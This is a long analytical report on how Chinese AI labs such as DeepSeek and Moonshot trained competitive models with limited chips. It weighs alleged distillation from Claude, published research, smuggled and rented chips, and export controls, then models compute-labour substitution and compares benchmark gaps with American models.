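The alleged campaigns were large enough to have such an effect. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, the 150,000 exchanges in the February report would total 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. The 12.1 million exchanges in the September report would total about 93 billion. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but gives no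 figures. People familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model.

Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning altogether. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that reasoning well in many settings typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. DeepSeek's work fits this view. R1-Zero learned to reason without any fine-tuning on another model's solutions, and DeepSeek has since put a growing share of its compute into reinforcement learning. A lab that wants to surpass its teacher model also has no other model to copy.

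### Ideas that cross in both directions

Published research has saved Chinese labs a lot of work. By Barnett's count, DeepSeek developed only five of V3's 17 listed innovations itself. Even news of a result can help, because it shows other labs what is possible. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, although OpenAI had revealed little about how the model worked.

Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, very speculatively, o1's at ten times that. Part of such a gap comes from timing. CSIS considers DeepSeek's early 2025 models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, half a year of progress across the field would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7.

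But American labs can read the same papers, as well as DeepSeek's. According to CSIS, researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, and American companies began adapting the techniques. Those companies had already discovered some of the methods independently and kept them secret. American developers have also begun to build products directly on Chinese open models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

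If a published method halves the compute that every lab needs, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. So open research explains why V3 cost less than older models better than it explains how DeepSeek could compete with richer labs that had the same papers. A lab that copies also falls behind while it works out the details and trains a new model. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs, which suggests that labs still need experiments even when they can copy.

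### Smuggled and rented chips

DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which it could buy legally until October 2023. According to CSIS, the analyst Ben Thompson regards V3's design as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, because many of the design's methods suit chips with slow links. Most of those methods would also help on H100s, so they are weaker evidence than the fact that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, though that isn't conclusive either.

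Sources disagree on whether DeepSeek also has banned chips. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, included about 10,000 H100s in its estimate of DeepSeek's fleet, and some Chinese media reported that R1 was trained on H100s. The United States has never allowed sales of the H100 to China, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it had. Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Nvidia replied that it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and that such smuggling seemed "farfetched".

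Large-scale smuggling probably did not begin before the second round of controls. CSIS cites reporting that there was almost no demand for it while Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the originals.

If DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s instead of H800s, the cost of the final run would hardly have changed, because the two chips train V3's architecture at about the same speed. Extra chips would, however, have let DeepSeek do more research. In a year, ten thousand H100s provide about 31 times the chip-hours used in V3's final run.

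Rented chips are the main issue for Moonshot. The company expects its releases to come half as often without overseas compute, so it must depend heavily on chips outside China. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026. Other Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

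K3's size makes it plausible that Moonshot depends on chips abroad. Pre-training K3 on the H800s that trained V3 would have taken about a year. Nvidia's GB200 system trains V3's architecture nearly three times as fast per chip as the H100 does, so access to newer chips abroad would make a large difference.

### What this leaves for MLA, FP8 and sparse attention

Distillation accounts for little of the saving from DeepSeek's technical methods. Claude's answers do not reveal how Claude stores its cache or which number format its developers trained it in. DeepSeek also published MLA in May 2024, months before the earliest date the American agencies give for the distillation campaigns. Its ablations compare models trained on the same text, so any text that came from an American model would have benefited both sides of the comparison.

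Distillation matters much more when people compare finished models from different labs. A model trained on Claude's outputs may score higher on programming tests than its compute and architecture alone would have allowed, which makes its developer look more efficient than it was.

MLA, FP8 training and sparse attention all built directly on published research. DeepSeek still had to test ways of turning these ideas into designs that worked in a large model. Extra chips could have allowed more of those tests, but they would not reduce the FLOP a model needs or the memory its cache takes up.

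American models may also have helped with the development of newer designs. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude for research on model architecture and to help build its training infrastructure. If so, some of the savings from using Claude could come from a more efficient architecture.

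## Did chip scarcity cause the efficiency gains?

Distillation and published research explain part of how Chinese labs trained good models cheaply, but the labs still had to turn ideas such as MLA and FP8 training into working designs. They did this while American export controls kept them short of chips. Many commentators concluded that the shortage had led to the new methods, and some concluded that the controls had therefore backfired.

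### The case for scarcity

Brookings argues in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1's release, that "scarcity fosters innovation". A company with plenty of chips feels little pressure to use them efficiently, because it can improve its models by adding more. DeepSeek's engineers could not do that, so they looked for ways to get more out of the chips they had. Brookings adds that China will eventually make its own advanced chips, and will then have efficient methods to run on them.

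Angela Zhang (2025), a law professor at the University of Southern California, likewise wrote that the export restrictions had "the opposite effect" to the one the U.S. government wanted.

Economists call this idea induced innovation. Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) traces it to John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", especially of ways to use less of whatever has become expensive. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why industry mechanised faster in 19th-century America, where workers were scarce, than in Britain. Robert Allen has similarly argued that the spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain because wages were high, and slowly in France and India because it would have saved less money there.

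### When scarcity encourages invention

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shows that scarcity can also slow invention. When workers are scarce, fewer of them can use a new machine, so firms earn less profit from adopting it. Labour scarcity encourages technologies that lower labour's marginal product (the extra output that one more worker adds), such as machines that take over workers' tasks, and discourages technologies that raise it. In most standard models of economic growth, new technology raises labour's marginal product.

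The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a new method doubles a lab's effective compute, so that 100 units of chips do the work of 200. The table shows how much a compute-poor lab and a compute-rich one would gain from it, under three assumptions about what models are worth.

| Value of a lab's models | Gain with 100 units of chips | Gain with 10,000 units of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of effective compute | 4.1 | 41 |
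| Logarithm (base 2) of effective compute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 if effective compute exceeds 150 units, otherwise 0 | 10 | 0 |

If a model's value grows with the square root of compute, the rich lab gains ten times as much from finding the method as the poor lab does. If all that matters is whether a model passes a certain level, only the poor lab gains, because the rich lab can pass it without the method.

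American companies' spending looks more like the square-root case. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), observes that companies usually spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because more capable models are so valuable. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* expected developers outside China to use DeepSeek's techniques to build bigger models. If efficient methods made extra chips less valuable, these companies would buy fewer chips. A general shortage of chips should therefore discourage efficiency research. DeepSeek could still be an exception if it could not have trained a competitive model without its methods.

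Scarcity can also change what inventors work on without making them invent more. In Acemoglu's theory, scarcity always pushes technology toward making an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, even when it slows progress overall.

### The replies to the scarcity argument

In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that all AI companies work on efficiency, whether or not they face export controls. Over 12 years, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a 262,000-fold reduction in total. American companies also optimise their models and sell small ones such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lin and Heim accept that scarcity may encourage efficiency research, but point out that scarcity also leaves less compute for experiments.

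They also argue that if having less compute led to better innovation, poor start-ups would lead the field instead of the companies that have spent the most on chips. This is a good reply to the claim that scarcity helps a lab overall, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that scarcity makes labs more efficient, since a poor lab could get more out of each chip and still have worse models.

The think tank CSIS accepts the scarcity argument "in one sense", because efficiency was the most attractive line of research open to DeepSeek. But it objects that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, was already obsessed with efficient computing before the export controls, though mainly to reduce delays in trading. It also argues that the controls should be judged against how far Chinese AI would have come without them. Jimmy Goodrich, a CSIS adviser, suggested that DeepSeek's team would be even more capable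 with more compute.

Amodei argues that V3 was no cheaper than the existing trend would predict. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. Anthropic spent "a few tens" of millions of dollars on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it trained seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3. Amodei also thinks V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in cost. On these estimates, V3 could have cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still been on trend.

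A factor of eight is too high for a gap of less than a year, but the argument still holds with a lower figure. If costs fall fourfold per year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in seven to ten months. Doubling this to account for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3's reported $5.6 million would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost $25 million to $35 million, or $20 million to $27 million under the slower trend that RAND cites. "A few tens of millions" is compatible with both ranges, but also with $60 million, in which case V3 would have beaten the trend by a factor of about two or three.

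Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he has a stake in the argument. The factor of two for quality is also a judgement, though he considers it generous to V3. A trend shows only how fast costs fall, and DeepSeek might have fallen behind it if chips had been plentiful and its researchers had cared less about efficiency.

Amodei concludes that the controls were "not the main factor" in DeepSeek's innovation, partly because he believes DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American labs. He bases this on the report that it had 50,000 Hopper chips. If the much lower figure attributed to Liang in 2026 is right, DeepSeek's shortage was worse than Amodei assumed.

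### What Liang has said about chips

Liang's July 2024 interview, translated by ChinaTalk, partly supports both sides. Liang named the chip embargo, not money, as DeepSeek's problem. He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to achieve "stronger model capability with limited resources", which is close to the scarcity argument.

In the same interview, however, Liang estimated that the best Chinese models might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same results. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training methods, and another to less efficient use of data. If he was right, almost two years of controls had not made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones.

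CSIS cites a similar statement by Liang, that Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power, and interprets it as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. Neither the interview nor Nvidia's tests support that reading. In the tests, H100s trained V3's architecture at about the speed DeepSeek had reached on H800s.

The other main source is the leaked record of Liang's meeting with investors in May 2026. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), in China's National Business Daily, reported that an institutional investor in DeepSeek had confirmed the record was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions. Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the comments spread. The suspension suggests that DeepSeek took the leak seriously, but does not confirm every sentence in the record.

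Liang's most quoted remark is stronger in English than in Chinese. Zhang Yushuo of Yicai translates it as saying that the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications "can be attributed to differences in computing power resources". In the Chinese text that 李 and 温 published, Liang begins with "we might think" and says the differences "can be regarded as" the result of compute. The remark is also about why China is behind rather than about DeepSeek's efficiency.

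Elsewhere in the record, Liang gives two different reasons for efficiency. One is that when compute is limited, a more efficient lab can train a larger model. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, he says of American labs' costs that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". But 李 and 温 also quote him as saying that low cost is part of DeepSeek's vision. He says its employees are ordinary people who know that users have to pay, while a commercial company has little incentive to make its models efficient.

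Liang's claim about commercial companies is doubtful, because a company that lowers its costs can keep its prices the same and earn more. Still, the passages suggest that DeepSeek would have done some work on efficiency even with plenty of chips.

### Whether the methods came before the shortage

Most of the ideas behind DeepSeek's methods predate the first export controls. Researchers used mixtures of experts in language models in 2017 and published PPO, the basis of GRPO, in the same year. Training with 8-bit numbers dates from 2018, and multi-query attention and sparse transformers from 2019. The controls could still have influenced all of DeepSeek's methods, because Liang founded the company in 2023, after the first controls.

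The shortage also began later than the controls. DeepSeek could use High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s from the start, and Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023. *DeepSeekMoE* came out in January 2024, less than three months after the H800 ban, and *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, followed a month later. DeepSeek had probably begun the experiments for both while it could still buy H800s. MLA appeared in May 2024 after months of work, so that project may have begun before or after the ban.

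These dates make it unlikely that the H800 ban itself prompted the mixture-of-experts or GRPO research. Scarcity could still have been a cause, because Liang could have expected the rules to tighten.

### Whether they save what the controls restricted

If the controls led a lab to develop a method, the method should save a resource the controls had made scarce. That resource was link speed between chips from October 2022, arithmetic speed from October 2023, and both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth from April 2025. For most of this period, labs could also buy only a limited number of good chips.

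The export controls are most clearly linked to DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism (splitting matrices across a server's chips), which it made because of the H800's slower NVLink. DualPipe and node-limited routing are less clearly linked to the controls than CSIS suggests, because they mainly deal with slow InfiniBand connections between servers, which are just as slow for an American lab with the same network.

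Mixtures of experts, FP8 and Muon reduce the chip-hours needed for training, so they help a lab that cannot buy more chips. But they help a lab that wants to save money or train a bigger model just as much, so their usefulness under scarcity is only weak evidence that scarcity caused the efficiency gains.

MLA is a poor match for the H20, the best chip that Chinese labs could legally buy after the 2023 rules. MLA does more arithmetic to read less memory, while the H20 has slow arithmetic and fast memory. On a version of that chip, Meng and Pan got faster generation by expanding MLA's cache into GQA's form. A team designing attention for the H20 would probably have chosen something else. MLA suits the H800, but it also suits the H100, and it lowers the cost of serving users anywhere.

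Sparse attention reduces both arithmetic and memory reads, so it would suit almost any chip. GRPO saves memory, but it requires generating many answers to each question, which takes a lot of chip time.

### What other labs did

Labs with plenty of compute invented many of the techniques that DeepSeek built on. Google developed multi-query attention and several early mixture-of-experts models, and OpenAI published sparse transformers. CSIS considers some of DeepSeek's techniques new, though American companies already had others. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds ways to make training more efficient. He estimates that most of these improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and a very few by 10.

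It is hard to say whether DeepSeek or American labs are more inventive, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and American labs mostly do not. A count of papers would therefore exaggerate DeepSeek's lead. But Amodei, who had good reason to play down DeepSeek's work, still called its improvements to the KV cache and mixtures of experts particularly innovative.

Chinese labs make a better comparison because they all faced the same controls but responded differently. Liang's interviewer remarked in 2024 that most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama models. Moonshot had H800s too, but trained Kimi K2 in BF16 and rejected DualPipe. MiniMax gave up linear attention for full attention in M2. Liang says in excerpts from the leaked meeting, published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), that serving models probably costs Alibaba or Tencent several times as much as it costs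 DeepSeek. He was speaking to his own investors, but if he was roughly right, scarcity is not enough to make a lab efficient.

DeepSeek also had more chips than most Chinese start-ups, and was the only one of the seven main start-ups with 10,000 A100s in reserve. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that larger Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) credits a mixture of well-timed chip purchases, in-house expertise and many small improvements. That mixture explains the difference between DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals, which a shortage they all faced cannot explain.

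Labs can be short of compute without export controls. Keller Jordan developed Muon in the United States while trying to train a very small model as fast as possible. The French company Mistral adopted mixtures of experts early and MLA later. Tight budgets may therefore encourage efficiency research in general. If so, the controls only added to a pressure that most labs already feel.

### More discoveries, or different ones

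Scarcity probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on. Liang has twice linked its architecture research to limited compute, and its papers repeatedly address the overhead of attention, memory and communication. The evidence that scarcity led to more discoveries is much weaker.

In 2024, Liang thought that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute as American labs for the same results. By 2026, according to an investor's question in The Low Down's translation, he was calling Chinese models more efficient than American ones. Scarcity could explain such a rapid change, but so could ordinary catching up with the help of published research and distillation. Liang also had an incentive to present Chinese models favorably in 2026, because he was talking to people whose money he wanted.

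His figures for 2026 allow a rough check. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had about a twentieth of their compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows fivefold a year, and Amodei that better methods make training four times as cheap. If both are right, matching a year-old American model takes

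1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20

of the compute that American labs use now, which is just what DeepSeek had. With the threefold yearly gain in algorithms that CSIS cites, it takes a fifteenth, so DeepSeek would be slightly ahead of the trend. If the lag was 18 months, DeepSeek was well behind the trend by either estimate, because matching so old a model should have taken less than a fiftieth. The calculation compares whole companies using a trend for single training runs, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. But it shows no sign of an unusual burst of efficiency.

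Scarcity also makes discoveries harder to test. A lab with a tenth of DeepSeek's chips would have had to test V3's innovations on much smaller models, which sometimes give misleading results.

### A verdict for each method

The conclusions below rely mostly on published papers because DeepSeek and Moonshot have not released the internal discussions that would show why they chose each project.

| Method | Did the chip controls cause it? | What would change the verdict |
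|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Probably, through the H800's slow links | Evidence that DeepSeek also avoided it on chips with full-speed links |
| DualPipe and node-limited routing | In small part, since the main bottleneck was InfiniBand | Tests showing much larger gains on H800s than on H100s |
| FP8 training | In small part; Moonshot trained in BF16 on the same chips | Evidence that American labs with H100s had tried FP8 and saw no need for it |
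| Fine-grained experts | They may have led DeepSeek to use more experts, but the idea is older | Plans showing that DeepSeek meant to keep building dense models until it ran short of chips |
| MLA | Probably not, since it cuts serving costs on any chip and suits the H20 badly | Early notes that give the chip shortage as the reason for the project |
| Sparse attention | Probably not, since long texts are expensive for every lab | Evidence that American labs use full attention for texts of a million tokens |
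| GRPO | Probably not, since its main saving is memory and it began before the shortage | Records showing that DeepSeek dropped the critic because it lacked chips |
| Muon | Not its invention, but perhaps Moonshot's early use of it in a large model | Evidence that American labs used it in large models before Moonshot did |
| mHC | Probably not, since it mainly stabilises a way to improve quality | Evidence that DeepSeek chose it as a substitute for a larger training run |

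Changes in chip supply may soon provide better evidence. DeepSeek has received many new chips and raised nearly $16 billion, while the November 2026 rule threatens Moonshot's access to the rented chips it depends on. If scarcity drives efficiency research, DeepSeek should gradually do less of it and Moonshot more. DeepSeek has not slowed down so far. Most of the new chips had arrived by May 2026, and in September it released V4.1-Flash, with a cache a quarter the size of V4-Flash's. But it may have designed that model before the chips arrived.

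## Can researchers' work replace experiment compute?

A lab that is short of chips cannot run as many experiments. It might compensate with more or better researchers, who choose experiments carefully and learn more from each one. Economists have begun to study how much experiment compute researchers' work can replace, partly because AI systems may soon supply huge amounts of research labour.

### A model with two inputs

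The usual model treats research output as a function of experiment compute, K, and researchers' labour, L:

output = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising lab will use σ% more compute per researcher. Economists call the function CES (constant elasticity of substitution) because σ does not depend on K or L. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

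Suppose that both inputs have equal weight and that a lab starts with one unit of each, which gives an output of 1. Then it loses nine tenths of its compute. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output falls to

(0.5 × √0.1 + 0.5 × √1)² = 0.43

The lab can get back to 1 by raising its labour to 2.8 units. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output falls to

1 / (0.5/0.1 + 0.5/1) = 0.18

More labour shrinks only the second term in the brackets. Even with unlimited labour, output cannot exceed 1/5 = 0.20.

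| Elasticity σ | Output with a tenth of the compute | Labour needed to restore output | Highest output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times | no limit |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | impossible | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | impossible | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.10 | impossible | 0.10 |

The value of 0.7 comes from a 2014 study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to the forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI has suggested it as a rough guide, though evidence from factories may have little relevance to AI labs.

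When compute changes only slightly, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) has little effect on how much output changes. A 10% cut in compute lowers output by about 5% whether σ is 2 or 0.5. To estimate σ, economists therefore need data from labs whose mix of compute and labour has changed a lot.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. If labs minimise their costs, then

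ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line that best fits the data is an estimate of σ.

They also tried a second version of the model. As models grow, the experiments that test ideas for them may have to grow too, so the same compute pays for fewer useful experiments. This version replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

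E = x · K/T

T is the compute the lab used to train its models that year, and x accounts for experiments being smaller than the full run. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over to the full run, x is 1,000.

The first version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute. The second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The table shows how the estimates changed when Whitfill and Wu varied the data.

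| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar. But with different compute prices, even the first version gives 0.89, which is below 1 and so makes the inputs weak complements.

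In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version uses the price of a FLOP, which fell relative to wages. Labs then appear to have shifted their spending toward the input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute could replace labour. The second uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Labs then appear to have spent a growing share on the input that had become more expensive, as they would if labour could not replace it.

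The data cannot show which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio varied, both could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming the number of frontier experiments never changes.

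Whitfill and Wu mention that adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ, which should not happen if the first version is right. This is weak evidence against that version because they calculated research compute from the same training figures.

Which version is correct matters a great deal to a compute-poor lab. The lab's total research compute matters in the first version, while the second depends on research compute relative to the size of the model the lab wants to train. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent 9.4 times as much on other R&D compute as on its final runs, compared with 7.1 times at Z.ai and 3.4 times at MiniMax. Chinese labs therefore have fewer experiments per final run than OpenAI, but this gap is far smaller than the gap in budgets, as long as they accept training smaller models.

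### Newer work on the elasticity

Papers from 2026 discuss the problem without solving it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates "inconclusive". They suggest that a lab could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also propose using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

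Scher likewise concludes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that outsiders do not know how much compute limits frontier research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour but leaves it out of its model.

The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that a CES function describes only a single period. Over time, discoveries can make the same chips more productive. If a new architecture halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. Whether this relieves the shortage depends, again, on which version is right. If the lab uses the saving to train a better final model, and its experiments have to scale up with that model, it can run no more of them than before.

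### Innovations whose gains grow with scale

A study of past innovations gives some reason to think that experiments do have to grow. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced that gain.

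The researchers first removed individual features from a small transformer, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding position, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes since the LSTM, the standard language model before the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap.

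Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high prediction error to 29 times at a lower one. By contrast, an early transformer and a modern one improved with scale at almost the same rate, so the refinements since 2017 seem to help small and large models about equally.

Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives the following gains.

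| Innovation | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7 times |
| All the scale-independent innovations combined | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20-fold. Between these two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.3.

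The exact figures deserve little confidence. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is enormous, and better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the original 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues did not run their own tests of training data or mixtures of experts, and they left out reinforcement learning. But when they varied the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the total.

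If this pattern continues, a lab that cannot scale will gain less than its rivals from the same published idea. It may also fail to recognise good ideas, because an innovation that matters most in large models can look modest or even harmful in small ones. According to Scher, Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer have described the opposite problem, that many ideas work well in small experiments but scale poorly. Larger experiments can correct both kinds of misleading result, and better judgement can only partly replace them.

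DeepSeek is less exposed to these problems than a university group. V3's pre-training used about 250 times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their total. Still, DeepSeek's series of small tests favours ideas whose benefits appear early, as mHC's did.

### Do compute-poor labs innovate faster?

Epoch AI thinks compute-rich labs probably find new methods faster than compute-poor ones. Compute-rich labs can run more experiments, and they gain more from innovations like the transformer, whose benefits grow with scale.

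American labs can also pay more for talent. According to Epoch, a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Epoch suspects that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If so, a Chinese lab that hopes to replace compute with talent has to compete for researchers against labs that have more compute and more talent.

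Epoch also points out that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these labs also had more researchers and money, and some of the discoveries, including the transformer by Barnett's count, needed little compute. Epoch acknowledges this last point but still thinks it significant that compute-rich labs made the discoveries.

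The best argument on the other side is that scarcity encourages risk-taking. A lab with little compute has to look for large savings, so it may try unusual designs that will probably fail but could save a great deal. A rich lab has more to lose from a failed training run, so it may keep to methods it trusts. DeepSeek's V4 is consistent with this, since it changed the attention, optimizer and residual connections in a single model. But a failed run does more harm to a lab that lacks the compute for a second one, and Chinese labs have also responded to scarcity with caution. Moonshot avoided FP8 arithmetic for Kimi K2 because of the risk to quality, and MiniMax returned to full attention for M2.

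### What DeepSeek's record adds

DeepSeek made important discoveries, including MLA and its fine-grained experts, with a small fraction of the leading labs' compute. This rules out only the most extreme form of complementarity, in which researchers can do nothing useful without frontier-sized experiments. DeepSeek also drew on published research, and its experiments were large enough for the models it wanted to train, so its success is compatible with both of Whitfill and Wu's versions. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with 20 times the compute.

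DeepSeek's record also suggests that how easily researchers' work can replace compute depends on the kind of work. Skilled researchers can make a lot of progress on communication schedules like DualPipe, which take little compute to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to help most with this kind of work, but they note that its gains are naturally limited. V3 ran at about 35% of its chips' BF16 peak, so perfect software could have made the same BF16 arithmetic less than three times as fast. The gains from new architectures have no such obvious limit, but testing them takes a lot of compute, as the spikes in V4's training showed.

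### AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips

The elasticity will matter more if AI systems take over research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. A lab with a twentieth of that capacity would still have the equivalent of a million researchers.

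Labour would then be plentiful even at a lab with little compute, and experiments would be the scarce input. In the CES example with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour with the same experiment compute multiplies output by 266 if σ is 2, but only by 2 if σ is 0.5. The AI researchers also run on chips, so a lab with a fixed number of chips has to take some away from experiments to run them.

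Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed. They expect it to prevent a runaway acceleration if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. AI researchers might get around it by extrapolating better from small runs, running experiments with less compute, or finding improvements that need no experiments. But most estimates of how much research labour achieves come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra compute. If so, the same labour would achieve less at a lab whose chip supply had stopped growing.

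Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human labour only if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain since coding agents appeared has been 9% per point, and rising.

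## What efficiency has not made up for

Efficient methods have made up for part of the Chinese labs' shortage of chips. But their best models still trail the American ones, and DeepSeek does not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use its models.

### How many months behind

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that on standard reasoning tests, V4-Pro beat two American models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did slightly worse than two from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that it was about three to six months behind the frontier.

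CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the gap at about eight months, which makes V4-Pro roughly equal to GPT-5. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of the nine use non-public tasks. The table shows six of the nine tests. For comparison, it includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as V4.

| Test | V4-Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
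| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 71 |

V4-Pro is close to GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and far behind on the last three, which DeepSeek's paper did not include. The mathematics and science tests are now too easy to separate the best models. Labs can also train models on public test questions, either deliberately or by accident when the questions end up in the training text.

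CAISI combined the results into one scale, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

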